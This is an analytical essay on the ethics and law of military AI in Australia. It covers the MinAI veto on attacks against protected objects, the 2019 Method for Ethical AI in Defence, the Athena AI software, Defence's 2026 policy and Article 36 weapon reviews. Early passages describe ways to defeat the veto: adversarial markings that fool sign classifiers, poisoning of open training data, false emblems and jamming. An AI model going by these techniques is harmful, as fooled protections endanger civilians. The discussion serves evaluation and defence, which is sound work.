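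The most relevant experiments that Galliott and Scholz discuss used road signs. One team put markings that looked like wear on a stop sign, and a classifier identified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed sign every time. Similar markings might also keep a classifier from recognizing a red cross. A second team found that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors, which have to find the sign in a whole scene. The first team had used cropped pictures, which made its classifier easier to fool.

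Galliott and Scholz accept that this needs more research. Their optimism rests on one set of altered signs failing to fool one kind of detector, which doesn't show that a determined enemy would fail too. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) still list vulnerability to small, deliberate changes to an image among the weaknesses of such software.

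Galliott and Scholz want to make MinAI's code and images open to everyone, so that researchers can find its flaws and poorer countries can afford it. Openness would also help attackers, and Hinck and colleagues warn that someone could slip corrupted images into the training data to create gaps in the protection. Galliott and Scholz also want the ability to recognise protected objects to become a recommended standard in Article 36 reviews. Conroy (2024), speaking at an international Red Cross and Red Crescent conference, said that strengthening those reviews was among the easiest improvements to achieve. If a detector proved cheap and reliable, the existing duty to take all feasible precautions might require armies to use it even without such a standard.

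### False emblems

The obvious way to defeat the veto is to paint a red cross on an ammunition depot. Suppose the enemy does this to 100 of the 980 lawful targets and the detector halts 90% of the attacks on them. It would then halt 134 lawful attacks instead of 49, and would not save any more hospitals.

Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which Additional Protocol I forbids. The ban on perfidy covers only deceptions that an army uses to kill, injure or capture an enemy, but a separate rule forbids misusing the emblem just to shield a depot, so their conclusion holds either way. They recognise that many fighters ignore the law and offer two practical replies. An emblem is easy to see from the air, so an army can ask the Red Cross whether it has a clinic there. Once the army knows that the emblem is false, the weapon no longer treats it as unexpected.

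These replies work well for a depot that stays in one place for a month, but are much weaker for a truck whose crew unrolls a red cross when they hear a drone. Hinck and colleagues think an emblem that can stop an attack automatically would be more tempting to misuse than a painted one. Even asking a human to confirm would give the people under attack time to shoot the weapon down. The operator might also never learn that a drone had spared a target, so misuse could go unnoticed.

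They propose digital certificates like those that browsers use to check websites. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could issue one to each hospital and revoke it after misuse. This would make a radio emblem hard to forge, though a corrupt hospital director could still let soldiers park tanks in the courtyard. The certificates would not make a painted cross or raised hands any harder to fake.

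An enemy might instead jam or damage the detector. Galliott and Scholz answer that anyone who does this in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the veto is unnecessary. This argument is too quick, because the law allows medics to carry light weapons to defend their patients, and a tank crew that jams a weapon may be parked beside a clinic that took no part in the jamming.

### People without markings

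Most civilians don't wear an emblem. If half of the 20 protected objects in the example had nothing the detector could recognise, it would prevent about 9 wrongful strikes instead of 18. The passenger train on the bridge also carries no protective symbol, so MinAI would stop the bomb only if someone had put trains on the list.

Hinck and colleagues would instead have weapons recognise combatants and spare everyone else. They suggest training software on people's posture and movement, and consider putting an electronic tag in every portable weapon so that an attacking system would spare anyone not carrying a tag. Insurgents would probably not tag their rifles, and fighters could learn to fake the posture that the software treats as wounded. Identifying fighters by how they move is also much closer to MaxAI than to following a short list of prohibitions.

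Information gathered before launch may protect more of these people than a better camera. Lewis (2022) recommends better communication between armies and aid organisations in *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict*. Scholz himself later took this approach when he, Devitt and colleagues proposed PAUSE, a trusted international network for sharing information about protected people and places.

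### Less care and more autonomy

A targeting team that trusts the veto may check its targets less carefully. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a related risk, "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because doing so lets them feel less guilty if things go wrong. Galliott and Scholz similarly warned that MaxAI might cause operators' moral skills to deteriorate, and this concern also applies, less strongly, to MinAI. In *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, Galliott and Scholz (2020) list complacency and the transfer of responsibility among MinAI's potential consequences. Their code for MinAI makes commanders, developers and defence departments accountable and calls for records of when responsibility passes between parties.

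With a detector that catches 90% of protected objects, complacency would have to raise the team's mistakes from 20 to 200 per 1,000 attacks before the army made as many wrongful strikes as it did without the detector. That seems unlikely. But if the detector catches only 45%, because half the protected people and objects are unrecognisable, an increase to about 36 would be enough. The objection is therefore much stronger where most of the people at risk are unmarked civilians. How people would respond is uncertain. In Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' experiments, mock AI labels made no significant difference to officer cadets' decisions to shoot, but people may respond differently if they expect the weapon to stop itself.

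MinAI might also make more autonomous weapons politically acceptable, because a government could cite the veto as proof that its weapons behave ethically. Galliott and Scholz's design keeps target selection outside the weapon, under normal military targeting processes, which is a good answer as long as people run them. But the same detector would work in a weapon that chose its own targets, and software that can recognise surrender would remove one of the main practical objections to building one.

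*Programmed to Obey (2025)*, an article in a human rights law journal, opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. The law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not require them to, so a person can choose to hold back. MinAI would stop an attack on a soldier with his hands up, but not one on an enemy conscript asleep beside his rifle, whom a human sniper might decide to leave alone.

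The sniper's mercy is a reason to keep people choosing targets, and MinAI is compatible with that. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a guest post on the ICRC's blog, calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. Galliott and Scholz feared that a ban on AI in weapons would block safeguards like theirs, but this narrower ban would still allow a veto in any weapon whose target a person had chosen.

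## The 2019 method for ethical AI in Defence

MinAI is a safeguard for the last seconds of an attack, but long before then the people who build and buy military software have to decide what data to train it on, what to show its users and who will answer for its mistakes. In 2019 DSTG, the TAS centre and Plan Jericho, an innovation programme in the Royal Australian Air Force, set out to write a practical method for making those decisions. They held a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August with 104 people from 45 organisations, including arms companies, universities, government departments and the ICRC.

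Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2021) published the outcome as *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a title that Roberson and colleagues later reused for their paper on Athena AI. Kate Devitt is a philosopher who worked for DSTG and the TAS centre, Michael Gan is an air force officer, and their co-author Jason Scholz had helped propose MinAI.

### How the workshop chose its topics

The organisers did not define AI. They set up eight tables, most of them each for a particular kind of military work, such as applying force or managing personnel, and asked the participants at each one to think of ethical problems that AI could cause there. Participants then posted "hypotheses" on a website, attached evidence for or against them, and voted. A hypothesis had to be something a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers encouraged people to post radical ideas, and even ideas they did not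 believe.

No table dealt with command, although the organisers acknowledged significant evidence that AI would affect command more than any other function. They left it out because it overlapped with everything else.

Only 56 of the 104 participants used the website. They posted 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, and voted 964 times. To go forward, a hypothesis needed at least 12 contributors, at least three pieces of evidence, and agreement from more than 80% of those who voted on it. It also needed a high enough score for the weight of its evidence, in which evidence against a hypothesis cancelled out evidence for it. The organisers combined the hypotheses that passed with advice from Defence and existing ethics guidelines. This gave them 20 topics, which they grouped under five "facets".

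| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what AI does? | Command; education |
| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Confidence; effectiveness; human factors; integration; resilience; scope; transparency |
| Trust | What would justify relying on it? | Authority pathway; data subjects; misuse and risks; safety; sovereign capability; supply chain; testing |
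| Law | How can its use stay within the law? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What records show what it did? | Accountability; explainability |

"Sovereign capability" means not depending on foreign suppliers, and an "authority pathway" is software that helps a person make a lawful decision before acting.

Voting of this kind is a good way to find out what a mixed group agrees on, but agreement is a poor guide to which ethical questions matter most. If someone had posted that Defence should never use a weapon that selects human targets by itself, and a quarter of the voters had disagreed, the idea would have dropped out. So would any idea with equally strong evidence on both sides. Some ideas probably dropped out because too few people voted on them, since the average hypothesis received fewer than 12 votes. The published report omits the hypotheses that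 failed, so outsiders cannot tell what they were.

Devitt declared in an appendix that she was also chief executive of the company that supplied the website. Defence used the website free of charge, and the thresholds probably shaped the result more than any commercial interest did.

Devitt and colleagues offer questions instead of principles because participants had noticed that existing sets of principles can contradict each other. Under responsibility, they warn about "moral crumple zones", researcher M. C. Elish's term for cases where the nearest operator takes the blame for the failure of a whole system. The danger in these cases is that an army finds somebody to blame too easily, whereas Sparrow feared that there would be nobody to blame.

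Some of the questions are quite technical, such as those about confidence. A classifier whose only categories are tanks and trucks may label a tractor a tank with high confidence. Devitt and colleagues therefore want software to indicate whether an object fits any available category, as well as which one fits best. They admit that it is unclear what a user should do with a confidence figure such as 65%.

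### The checklist, the risk matrix and the assurance plan

Devitt and colleagues turned the topics into three tools for people who run AI projects. The shortest is a six-item checklist. Suppose a company used it while developing the loitering weapon that the major later sends over the valley.

1. *Describe the military context.* The company would write that infantry units will use the weapon against enemy soldiers in open country.
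2. *Explain the types of decision that the AI supports.* An appendix separates one-off decisions from sequences, and decisions by one party from those that involve several. Choosing whether to dive is a one-off decision, but the enemy's choices affect it too, because soldiers might fake a surrender.
3. *Explain how the AI works with human operators, and what prevents misuse.* The company would have to state who can call the weapon off, and for how long after launch.
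4. *Explain which ethical frameworks the project uses.* Examples include the Australian government's AI ethics principles and those of the US Department of Defense.
5. *Employ experts to guide development.* Devitt and colleagues suggest specialists in military ethics, law, decision science, human factors and data science.
6. *Verify and validate the system.* The company would test whether the weapon meets its specification and whether it does what its users need, which should include trials with people who are surrendering.

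None of the items has a standard for an adequate answer. The company could complete the third by writing that nobody can call the weapon off after launch. Still, that written admission would be very useful to whoever decides whether to buy the weapon, and to any later inquiry.

The ethical risk matrix is a table that the project team keeps up to date. It has eight columns, shown here as rows, with an example from Devitt and colleagues and an invented one about surrender.

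| Column | Published example | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | An unspecified project activity | Training the target classifier |
| Ethical issue | Unjust bias in the algorithm | Attacks on soldiers who are surrendering |
| Risk to the project's objectives if nobody deals with the issue | High | High |
| Actions | Evaluate the bias and reduce it | Collect images of surrender and test the classifier on them |
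| Timeline | First two quarters | Before live trials |
| Outcome | Less risk to the project, for example through more support from stakeholders | A measured error rate for surrender |
| Person responsible | Stakeholder 1 | Head of testing |
| Status | 50% complete | Not started |

The matrix's best feature is that every issue has a named person and a date. If the weapon later kills prisoners, investigators can see who knew about the problem and what they did. Applying Miller's account requires this sort of evidence, because he holds people responsible for what they knew or should have known.

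The risk column is a mistake, or at least badly worded, because it covers risk to the project, not to the people the weapon might kill. The two often go together, since a massacre would probably end the programme. They differ when the customer would not notice the harm, for example if the classifier often mistook farmers' tools for rifles in a region with few journalists. Adding a column for who might get hurt, and how badly, would take almost no work.

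The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), is for larger programmes. A contractor has to write one if the project's ethical risk is "above a certain threshold". Devitt and colleagues give no value for the threshold, and the matrix has no scale on which to set one. They also don't say who assesses the risk. Two companies could rate the same weapon differently, and the one that rated it as low risk would have much less work to do.

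The plan covers much the same ground as the checklist, but in the form of contractual duties. The contractor must also:

- set the design milestones at which it will run legal and ethical tests
- explain how it will supervise subcontractors
- work out what training operators and maintainers need
- describe how it will answer the questions under the five facets

Some contracts would also require a working group on legal and ethical assurance. Defence would use the plan to follow the contractor's progress and prepare for Article 36 reviews. This tool had the best chance of changing what companies do, because they would owe the plan under a contract, whereas they could ignore a checklist. It was also the least finished tool, and its draft has a row of Xs in place of the reference number for an Australian Defence framework for ethical AI.

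### A trial on an imagined command system

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) describes the first formal application of the method. One person worked on it full time from mid-November 2020 to mid-February 2021, applying the method to an imagined system for tactical command and control (directing forces during an operation). The system was modelled on Allied IMPACT, research software from Australia, the United States, Britain and Canada that lets one person direct many uncrewed vehicles. In a 2018 exercise, one operator managed 17 vehicles, which would have taken 68 people at the usual four per vehicle.

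The operator of Allied IMPACT starts a task, such as "search an area", by calling a "play", a term from American football. The software recommends a vehicle and a route, and the operator approves them. A module called COMPACT checks the plan against policies, such as rules about airspace. Before the operator can release a weapon, another module takes them through nine steps that reflect the law of armed conflict. For the imagined version, the researchers added software that estimates the operator's mental workload from voice and eye movements. When the operator seems overloaded, this software shows less information and takes over some tasks.

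The researchers examined this system under each of the 20 topics and wrote seven short scenarios about the serious risks they saw. In one, a ground robot enters a building, finds toys and children's books, and classifies the people inside as probably children. Soldiers outside think the occupants are fighters but aren't sure. The commander relies on the robot's classification and uses tear gas instead of lethal force. The people who run out are enemy fighters, and they inflict casualties.

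In another scenario, software takes over the allocation of vehicles from a tired operator, but its rules forbid it to reassign any that the operator has already placed. It makes one slightly poor choice after another until several missions fail. The operator is notified of each choice but is busy and doesn't read every notice. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether it would be fair to hold the operator accountable, especially as the system had, by design, reduced the information on the screen. This is a more realistic version of the responsibility gap than Sparrow's because no machine in it has anything like beliefs or values, but it is still unclear who made the bad decision.

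The other scenarios cover:

- a borrowed drone whose owner's rules forbid it to follow allied troops across a border
- a safeguard that blocks the only route fast enough for an urgent mission
- a cyberattack that leaves one person to control 30 vehicles by hand
- a voice-analysis tool that misjudges women and people from ethnic minorities
- an officer who misses promotion because the eye-tracker mistakes a medical condition for inattention

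The researchers' main proposals were for Defence as a whole. They wanted an accountability framework that specifies what operators and commanders must know about a recommendation before it is fair to hold them accountable for it. They wanted operators and commanders to learn how the software reaches its decisions as well as how to use it, and designers to learn when their military colleagues will have to answer for the software's behaviour. They also called for a policy on how Defence collects, processes and stores data.

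For developers, they suggested confidence measures, tools for designing new plays during a mission, and shared standards for combining components from different countries. They also pointed out that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the best one, because a less efficient algorithm that reasons more like people do could be more helpful to the person making the decision.

Gaetjens and colleagues found the method comprehensive and effective overall, but listed several problems. It had too many topics for a small team and no way to tell which ones mattered for a given system, so they proposed rating each from 1 to 3 at the start. It also left contested terms such as "ethical risk" undefined. The three tools needed more detail, and their connection to the facets was unclear. Some topics were too narrow. "Accountability", for example, dealt mostly with keeping records, when the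 harder question is who should answer for the outcome.

The case study is a limited test of the method, because Devitt helped write both and the team used only parts of the checklist. The team did not try the matrix or the assurance plan, or test the scenarios with operators. More worryingly, none of the seven scenarios describes harm to a civilian. They cover failed missions and harm to friendly troops and Defence's own staff. Leaving out civilian harm is surprising in an ethical study of a system that can release weapons, though the team might have included it with two more months.

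### How legal and ethical advice shaped Athena AI

Athena AI is a better example of the method in use because a company was developing it as a product. The software warns about people who are surrendering, injured or not fighting, and about protected symbols. Its designers had in mind cases such as a vehicle driving through a city, where the likely harm to bystanders changes from second to second.

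The team received legal and ethical advice early. According to Roberson and colleagues, a former military lawyer wrote scenarios about difficult decisions made with limited intelligence, which the team used to design the first user interface and set the software's rules. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then worked out how the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement might be written in code. They produced a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months to account for changes in the law and the performance of its neural networks.

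The team also filled in a worksheet from the Open Data Institute, which prompted questions such as what would happen if the system mislabelled something. The team recorded the answers in a risk matrix, which it reviews at every milestone. As a result of this work, the software shows its confidence levels and the probability of blast damage along with its labels. The developers can trace each network back to its training data, settings and test results.

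These are sensible features, and a company without ethicists might well have left some of them out. It is harder to know how much difference the advice made, because Roberson and colleagues do not describe the earlier design or name a feature that the company dropped on ethical grounds. They list "improved ethical decision making" as a measure of the project's success but give no result for it. One of them worked for Athena AI and four for the TAS centre, which had helped to design the software's legal and ethical side.

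The Athena AI project began in 2018, and some of its working practices became the method's tools, so it is not an independent test of the method. This overlap may count in the method's favour, since at least one company had found the tools usable before Defence published them.

### What Defence has adopted since

Devitt and colleagues state that their report does not represent an official Defence position and describe the tools as still under internal review. The Australian government's 2024 policy on AI excluded the defence portfolio, as InnovationAus reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*.

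Defence released its own policy in March 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026). The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) applies to all AI in the department and the armed forces, from research to disposal, including the most advanced general-purpose models. It has three requirements:

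- The use of AI must be lawful.
- It must follow five principles, under which AI is accountable, explainable, human-centric, reliable and secure, and designed to limit unintended bias and harm.
- Controls must be proportionate to the risk.

The policy does not list the 2019 method among its related documents, and it contains no checklist, matrix or assurance plan. It does include some of the same ideas in another form. Under the policy, "accountability cannot be transferred to a technology", and every AI system must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who documents and accepts its risks and limitations. When a different officer takes over, for instance as the system moves from purchase into service, the first must pass on what is known about the risks.

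Naming an Accountable Officer goes some way towards the accountability framework that Gaetjens and colleagues wanted, and it resembles Miller's idea of attaching responsibility to particular posts. It is fairer than blaming the commander, because the officer has seen the risks in writing. But the policy does not settle how much an operator must understand before it is reasonable to hold them to account. The officer will also have to answer for a bad outcome that they may not have been able to prevent.

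The policy also doesn't require a human to approve each attack. It lists several "control models", including one in which machines work with other machines, and makes the Accountable Officer responsible for choosing a suitable one. *From hardware to algorithms*, by Veñegas, reports that before a 2026 defence conference, two officials described a more restrictive approach, in which AI ranks options and commanders make the final decision. That may well be how Defence uses AI now, but the policy would allow less restrictive uses.

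Much depends on the detailed rules. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, reported that Defence was still reviewing how to turn the policy into an operational standard, and that existing doctrine on targeting and the law of armed conflict left a gap. For example, the doctrine does not settle what standard a soldier has to meet when an ally's software recommends a target and the soldier has seconds to authorise the attack.

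Commentators disagree about whether the policy is too weak or too demanding. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* recommends that Australia refrain from automating certain decisions and announce that it has done so. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* warns that traceability and accountability duties may be hard to apply in electronic warfare, the contest to jam or deceive radios and radars. Both criticisms could be right. Devitt and colleagues had already noted that people in electronic warfare rely on autonomous systems because they cannot process the information fast enough themselves. After-the-fact records are also the least useful form of control in this field.

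### The politics of trust

Even a perfect set of rules would not satisfy some critics. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an article in the journal Critical Military Studies, examines how American, British and Australian military documents use the words "trust" and "ethics". It broadly argues that armed forces believe they need autonomous systems to keep their advantage, but cannot adopt them unless soldiers, the public and allies trust the machines. Because armed forces expect people to trust machines that seem ethical, ethics becomes a means of getting the technology into service. In this view, discussion turns to how to build a trustworthy weapon, and people stop asking whom the armed forces will use it against and for what purpose.

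The argument builds on the work of the political theorist Maja Zehfuss, who holds that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war rather than restrain it. As one example, the article contrasts Israel's use of AI systems in Gaza with its claim to have the world's most moral army. A targeting system could keep flawless records and still serve a campaign that many people think is wrong.

The article's Australian evidence includes a strategy in which the navy says it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as if trust were certain to follow. The article also quotes Devitt, who said that nobody wants to be "the baddies" and that Australia should be a "strong, powerful, terrifying goodie". It treats the 2019 method as part of the same pattern, because Devitt and colleagues present trust and ethics as closely linked and offer tools to "ethically de-risk" projects.

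The tools are better evidence for this reading than the quotations are. The matrix measures risk to the project, and its sample outcome is more support from stakeholders. The checklist covers the military context, but the contexts in the appendix are functions such as "force protection" and "enterprise logistics", so a company could complete every item without mentioning an enemy, a country or a war.

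The evidence that this language speeds up adoption is much weaker. The article acknowledges that it has not traced how talk of trust affects military practice or policy. It also concentrates on documents where such talk is prominent, so it cannot show how much the rest of military planning depends on that talk. Governments might have bought the same aircraft and submarines even if nobody had written about trusted autonomy. The claim that questions about the purpose of war have disappeared from these documents is easier to check, and it looks right at least for the method's three tools.

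Devitt and colleagues could reply that such questions belong elsewhere. An engineer who designs a classifier doesn't decide whether Australia goes to war, and few people would want a contractor to. The law of armed conflict makes the same division. It protects a hospital equally whether or not the attacking army has a just cause, so software that helps spare the hospital is worth having in either case, perhaps most of all in an unjust war.

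As well as promoting trust, the report discusses automation bias at length and recommends that people learn when not to rely on a system. It also raises the possibility that researchers should sometimes withhold their work to prevent misuse.

This reply is strong on the decision to go to war but weaker on sales and alliances. A company that sells targeting software to a foreign government has some idea of whom that government is fighting, as does Defence when it shares a system with an ally. The scenario about the borrowed drone shows that the researchers had thought about alliances in practical terms. The checklist could include an item on who else will have the system and what they are likely to do with it, without requiring an engineer to settle foreign policy.

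### What defence funding did and did not prevent

Defence has published criticism of its own policies, which suggests that it did not simply pay for the answers it wanted. Gaetjens and colleagues told Defence that gaps in its policies left it open to serious operational damage, and DSTG published their findings. The Army has since published much more awkward questions. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army Research Centre's journal, the editors ask whether the arms race in military AI is as inevitable as people claim. They also ask who should bear the consequences of Australia's choices, and observe that in war it is too often the innocent who do.

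Funding probably had more influence on which questions became tools. The workshop began from ways in which Defence could use AI, and its list of attending organisations includes no group that campaigns for a ban. Participants could propose a ban, but a proposal that divided the room could not pass the vote. Proposals that passed went through further consultation with DSTG, the armed forces and the TAS centre. This process could produce a method for building AI, with little in it about whether to build it, without anyone censoring proposals.

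The tools have no step at which a team stops a project. In the Athena AI project, the team checked whether each ethical risk had been dealt with, had disappeared through a design change, or needed further monitoring, but the list did not include cancelling the product. Devitt and colleagues report the view that Defence should deploy AI only after tests show that it is effective, but an effective weapon can still be one that nobody should build. An Article 36 review can stop a weapon, but only because using it would be unlawful.

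## Legal review and control across a weapon's life

Australian lawyers have worked for years on how such a review should treat weapons that use AI. Much of their work came from the *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*, an A$9 million programme that the TAS centre funded at the University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra. It ran from January 2019 to June 2024, according to its project page.

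### The Queensland and UNSW programme

Rain Liivoja, a legal scholar at Queensland, and Jai Galliott led the programme. At the time it was the biggest investment anywhere in understanding the social side of military robotics, according to the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019). Liivoja wanted to clarify the legal and ethical limits on autonomous systems and find ways autonomy could help armed forces obey the law. In some high-risk situations, he said, such systems might be more reliable than people and so save lives. Galliott was more interested in the users, and thought people and machines could hardly work together well until researchers understood the users' legal and ethical values.

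Neither aim covered whether Australia should have autonomous weapons at all, which is unsurprising given who funded the work. Some of the researchers also had ties to the funder. Kate Devitt held posts at both Queensland and the TAS centre when she and Damian Copeland, a Queensland lawyer, described the country's policies in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*. Their colleague Lauren Sanders had served in the Army as a signals officer and then a legal officer.

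Most of the Queensland lawyers' reports are about procedure. The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* page lists a study of what states have told the UN about their legal reviews, an account of a three-day expert meeting in Sydney in April 2024, and workshop reports on assurance and on responsibility. Barnold Law (2024), a legal blog, quotes a list of themes, apparently from the Sydney report, that includes the role of companies in a review and how much states should tell each other about their reviews.

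### Australia's "system of control"

In 2019 Australia submitted a paper on control to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. The paper's central idea is that people control a weapon through many decisions, most of them made long before anyone uses it.

Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, uses a rifle to explain this. A government decides to buy it, testers check that it shoots straight, lawyers confirm that its use would be lawful, instructors train the soldier, and commanders say when the soldier may fire. The Australian system has nine stages, from setting the government's strategic priorities to an evaluation after the fighting, which feeds back into all the other stages. This table groups the main decisions and applies them to the weapon in the valley.

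| Point in the weapon's life | Who decides | What they decide | The weapon in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The government | Which kinds of weapon the armed forces need | Buy loitering weapons for the infantry |
| Design | Defence and the manufacturer | What the machine does alone and what limits to build in | It can attack armed people for up to an hour |
| Testing | Engineers and trial users | Whether it meets its specification and its users' needs | It passes trials with staged surrenders |
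| Legal review | Defence lawyers | Whether its expected use is lawful, and on what conditions | Open country only |
| Training | The Army | Who may use it and what they must know | The major learns what it can recognise |
| Rules of engagement and targeting directives | The government and senior commanders, with legal advice | When, where and against whom troops may use it | Enemy infantry in this valley |
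| Launch | The major | Whether to use it now | She launches it at noon |
| After-action evaluation | Commanders and investigators | What to change at the earlier points | They ask why it attacked prisoners |

Sanders points out that if the design and the limits on deployment are good enough, a fully autonomous weapon could kill lawfully without any human involvement after the decision to deploy it.

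Proportionality is the obvious difficulty, because the military value of a target can change within minutes. Sanders proposes that programmers or commanders could block the weapon from any strike where it cannot adequately assess that value or the likely civilian harm. In practice, this restriction might confine the weapon to places without civilians.

She thinks the system is a useful starting point but far from complete. Australia had not said what standard a machine must meet at each stage, how a limit imposed at one stage would bind people at the next, or which legal judgements it would never delegate. Because the system mostly describes what modern armed forces already do, it is easy to adopt, but a defence department could also adopt it without changing anything.

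### What an Article 36 review asks

Legal review has the clearest treaty basis of any stage. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether international law would ever prohibit its use.

*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes how a weapon is legally reviewed. The reviewer first checks whether treaties or customary law ban or restrict the weapon itself. If they do not, the reviewer considers whether the way the armed forces would normally expect to use it could satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewer also needs to know what operators will understand about it, because they must be reasonably confident about how it will behave before they deploy it.

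Most of the second step is easy for a rifle. As Sanders and Copeland (2020) point out in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the reviewer presumes that the soldier holding it will obey the law. If software decides what to attack, the reviewer can't make that presumption and has to examine whether the software, which has no legal duties of its own, does the soldier's job lawfully.

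The tests also become harder to interpret. A reviewer can ask how often a bullet hits its target at 300 metres. For the weapon in the valley, Sanders would want to know whether the software correctly identifies objects from sensor data, and whether it can break off an attack if something else enters the blast area. The law sets no minimum success rate, so Sanders treats the choice of one as a policy decision about how much legal risk a state accepts.

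Article 36 has weaknesses unrelated to AI. States review their own weapons and need not publish the results. Only a minority of the countries bound by the article systematically review all their new weapons, according to *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews weapons under its own policy, a practice older than the treaty, according to the institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

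Buchan (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Reading, thinks reviews can also inform commanders about how to use complex technology lawfully. A review that produced only a yes or no would waste much of what the lawyers had learned. A commander would benefit far more from a page stating, for example, that the weapon often fails to recognise surrender at dusk.

### A new target-recognition model after approval

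A traditional review happens at a fixed point and covers the years that follow, which works for a rifle because it changes little. But suppliers increasingly deliver military AI as a service and retrain it while it is in use (Opinio Juris, *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, 2026), so it is unclear when a modified system is "new" enough to need another review.

Suppose the lawyers approve the valley weapon in March. In the trials, actors staged 600 surrenders and the weapon attacked none of them. If the trials were realistic, that is good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it would attack fewer than one surrendering group in 200. In June the enemy starts to cover its rifles with cloth, and the weapon misses many of its targets. The manufacturer retrains the classifier on new pictures, and it now finds covered rifles very well.

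Retraining a weapon to detect concealed rifles can unintentionally change how it responds to people who surrender, because the same network recognises surrender. A classifier that has learned to find rifles under cloth may also wrongly detect them under a white flag. A manufacturer that stages 50 surrenders and sees no attacks could release the update without finding this fault.

Fifty clean trials are much weaker evidence than 600, since they are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. If the new version attacked one surrendering group in 50, four times the limit that the earlier trials supported, it would still have a 36% chance of passing (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). The lawyers' approval in March relied on a limit on the failure rate that nobody has established for the June version.

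*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) holds that retraining, a model update or learning in the field should require a new legal review if it changes the system's behaviour, because the system in use is no longer the one the lawyers reviewed. This seems right for the June update, but it would be absurd for a patch that corrects spelling on the operator's screen. Delay can also be a military disadvantage. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre on adaptable robots starts from the principle that the side that adapts faster has the advantage in war. If the review took three months, soldiers would spend those months with a weapon that couldn't find the enemy.

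A sensible test would be whether the change could affect any fact on which the earlier approval depended. The June update could, unlike the spelling patch, so the lawyers should at least see new surrender trials of the same size, even if they do not repeat the rest of the review. If the Army also wanted to use the weapon in a town, the lawyers would have to redo their assessment of civilians and proportionality from the start, even if the code had not changed.

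The weakness of this test is that an engineer usually decides first whether a change is important. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) identifies the same danger in American procurement, where teams may treat a significant change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the stricter checks. The original approval could reduce this risk by listing the changes that need no further review and the tests that any other change must pass. Lawyers would then settle the question before the infantry urgently needed an update.

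Copeland has long argued that legal review should be a continuing process. In 2020 he and Sanders wrote that weapons capable of machine learning would need ongoing review, perhaps throughout their lives, to assess changes they made to themselves. *The Role of Article 36 Legal Reviews Across the Military AI Assurance Lifecycle*, which he contributed to the Australian Army Journal's 2026 special issue, treats legal review as part of the wider work of assurance. The issue's editors, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, want assurance to run from research and design through procurement, testing and legal review, and into use.

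If Baker is right that few weapons learn in the field, manufacturers' updates are the more pressing problem. They are also easier to govern, because each has a date, a version number and someone who decided to release it.

### How predictable a weapon has to be

Both reviewers and the major need to foresee what a weapon will do. Diplomats at the CCW have therefore repeatedly considered requiring autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable", but have failed to agree. Liivoja examines this idea in his article for the special issue. The article's argument appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

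He distinguishes, roughly, between whether the machine performs as it did in tests (technical predictability) and whether its users can foresee what it will do in a particular place (operational predictability). The valley weapon might identify rifles correctly 95% of the time, month after month, while the major has no idea whether shepherds with hunting guns will cross the valley that afternoon.

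Limits on the weapon's task, area and time help with the second problem. A working paper for the CCW (United Nations, 2019) notes that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable because of its surroundings, and that such limits can reduce this to some extent. It adds that machine learning brings a risk of unpredictability inherent in the software.

Liivoja traces how predictability went from an engineering description to a proposed standard for governing weapons. He finds in its favour that it already has a basis in the law of armed conflict, since nobody can take precautions against effects they cannot foresee, and that engineers can measure at least some of it.

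He also finds four difficulties. The term is open-ended, because a weapon might be predictable to its designer but not to a tired lieutenant. Criteria are hard to set before anyone knows where the weapon will be used. Armed forces want to be unpredictable to the enemy. And predictability is hard to separate from reliability, traceability and explainability.

The point about the enemy is probably the least serious of these. A drone can take a random route to a target its operator has chosen, so the operator can predict the result even though the enemy cannot predict the path. Some conflict remains, because an enemy who learns exactly what the software looks for can disguise it, as the cloth-covered rifles show.

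The overlap with reliability is a bigger problem for a treaty. A weapon that attacked every surrendering soldier it detected would be predictable. It would also be easy to trace and explain if its makers had kept good records. A rule that required only predictability would allow it, so other rules would have to forbid it.

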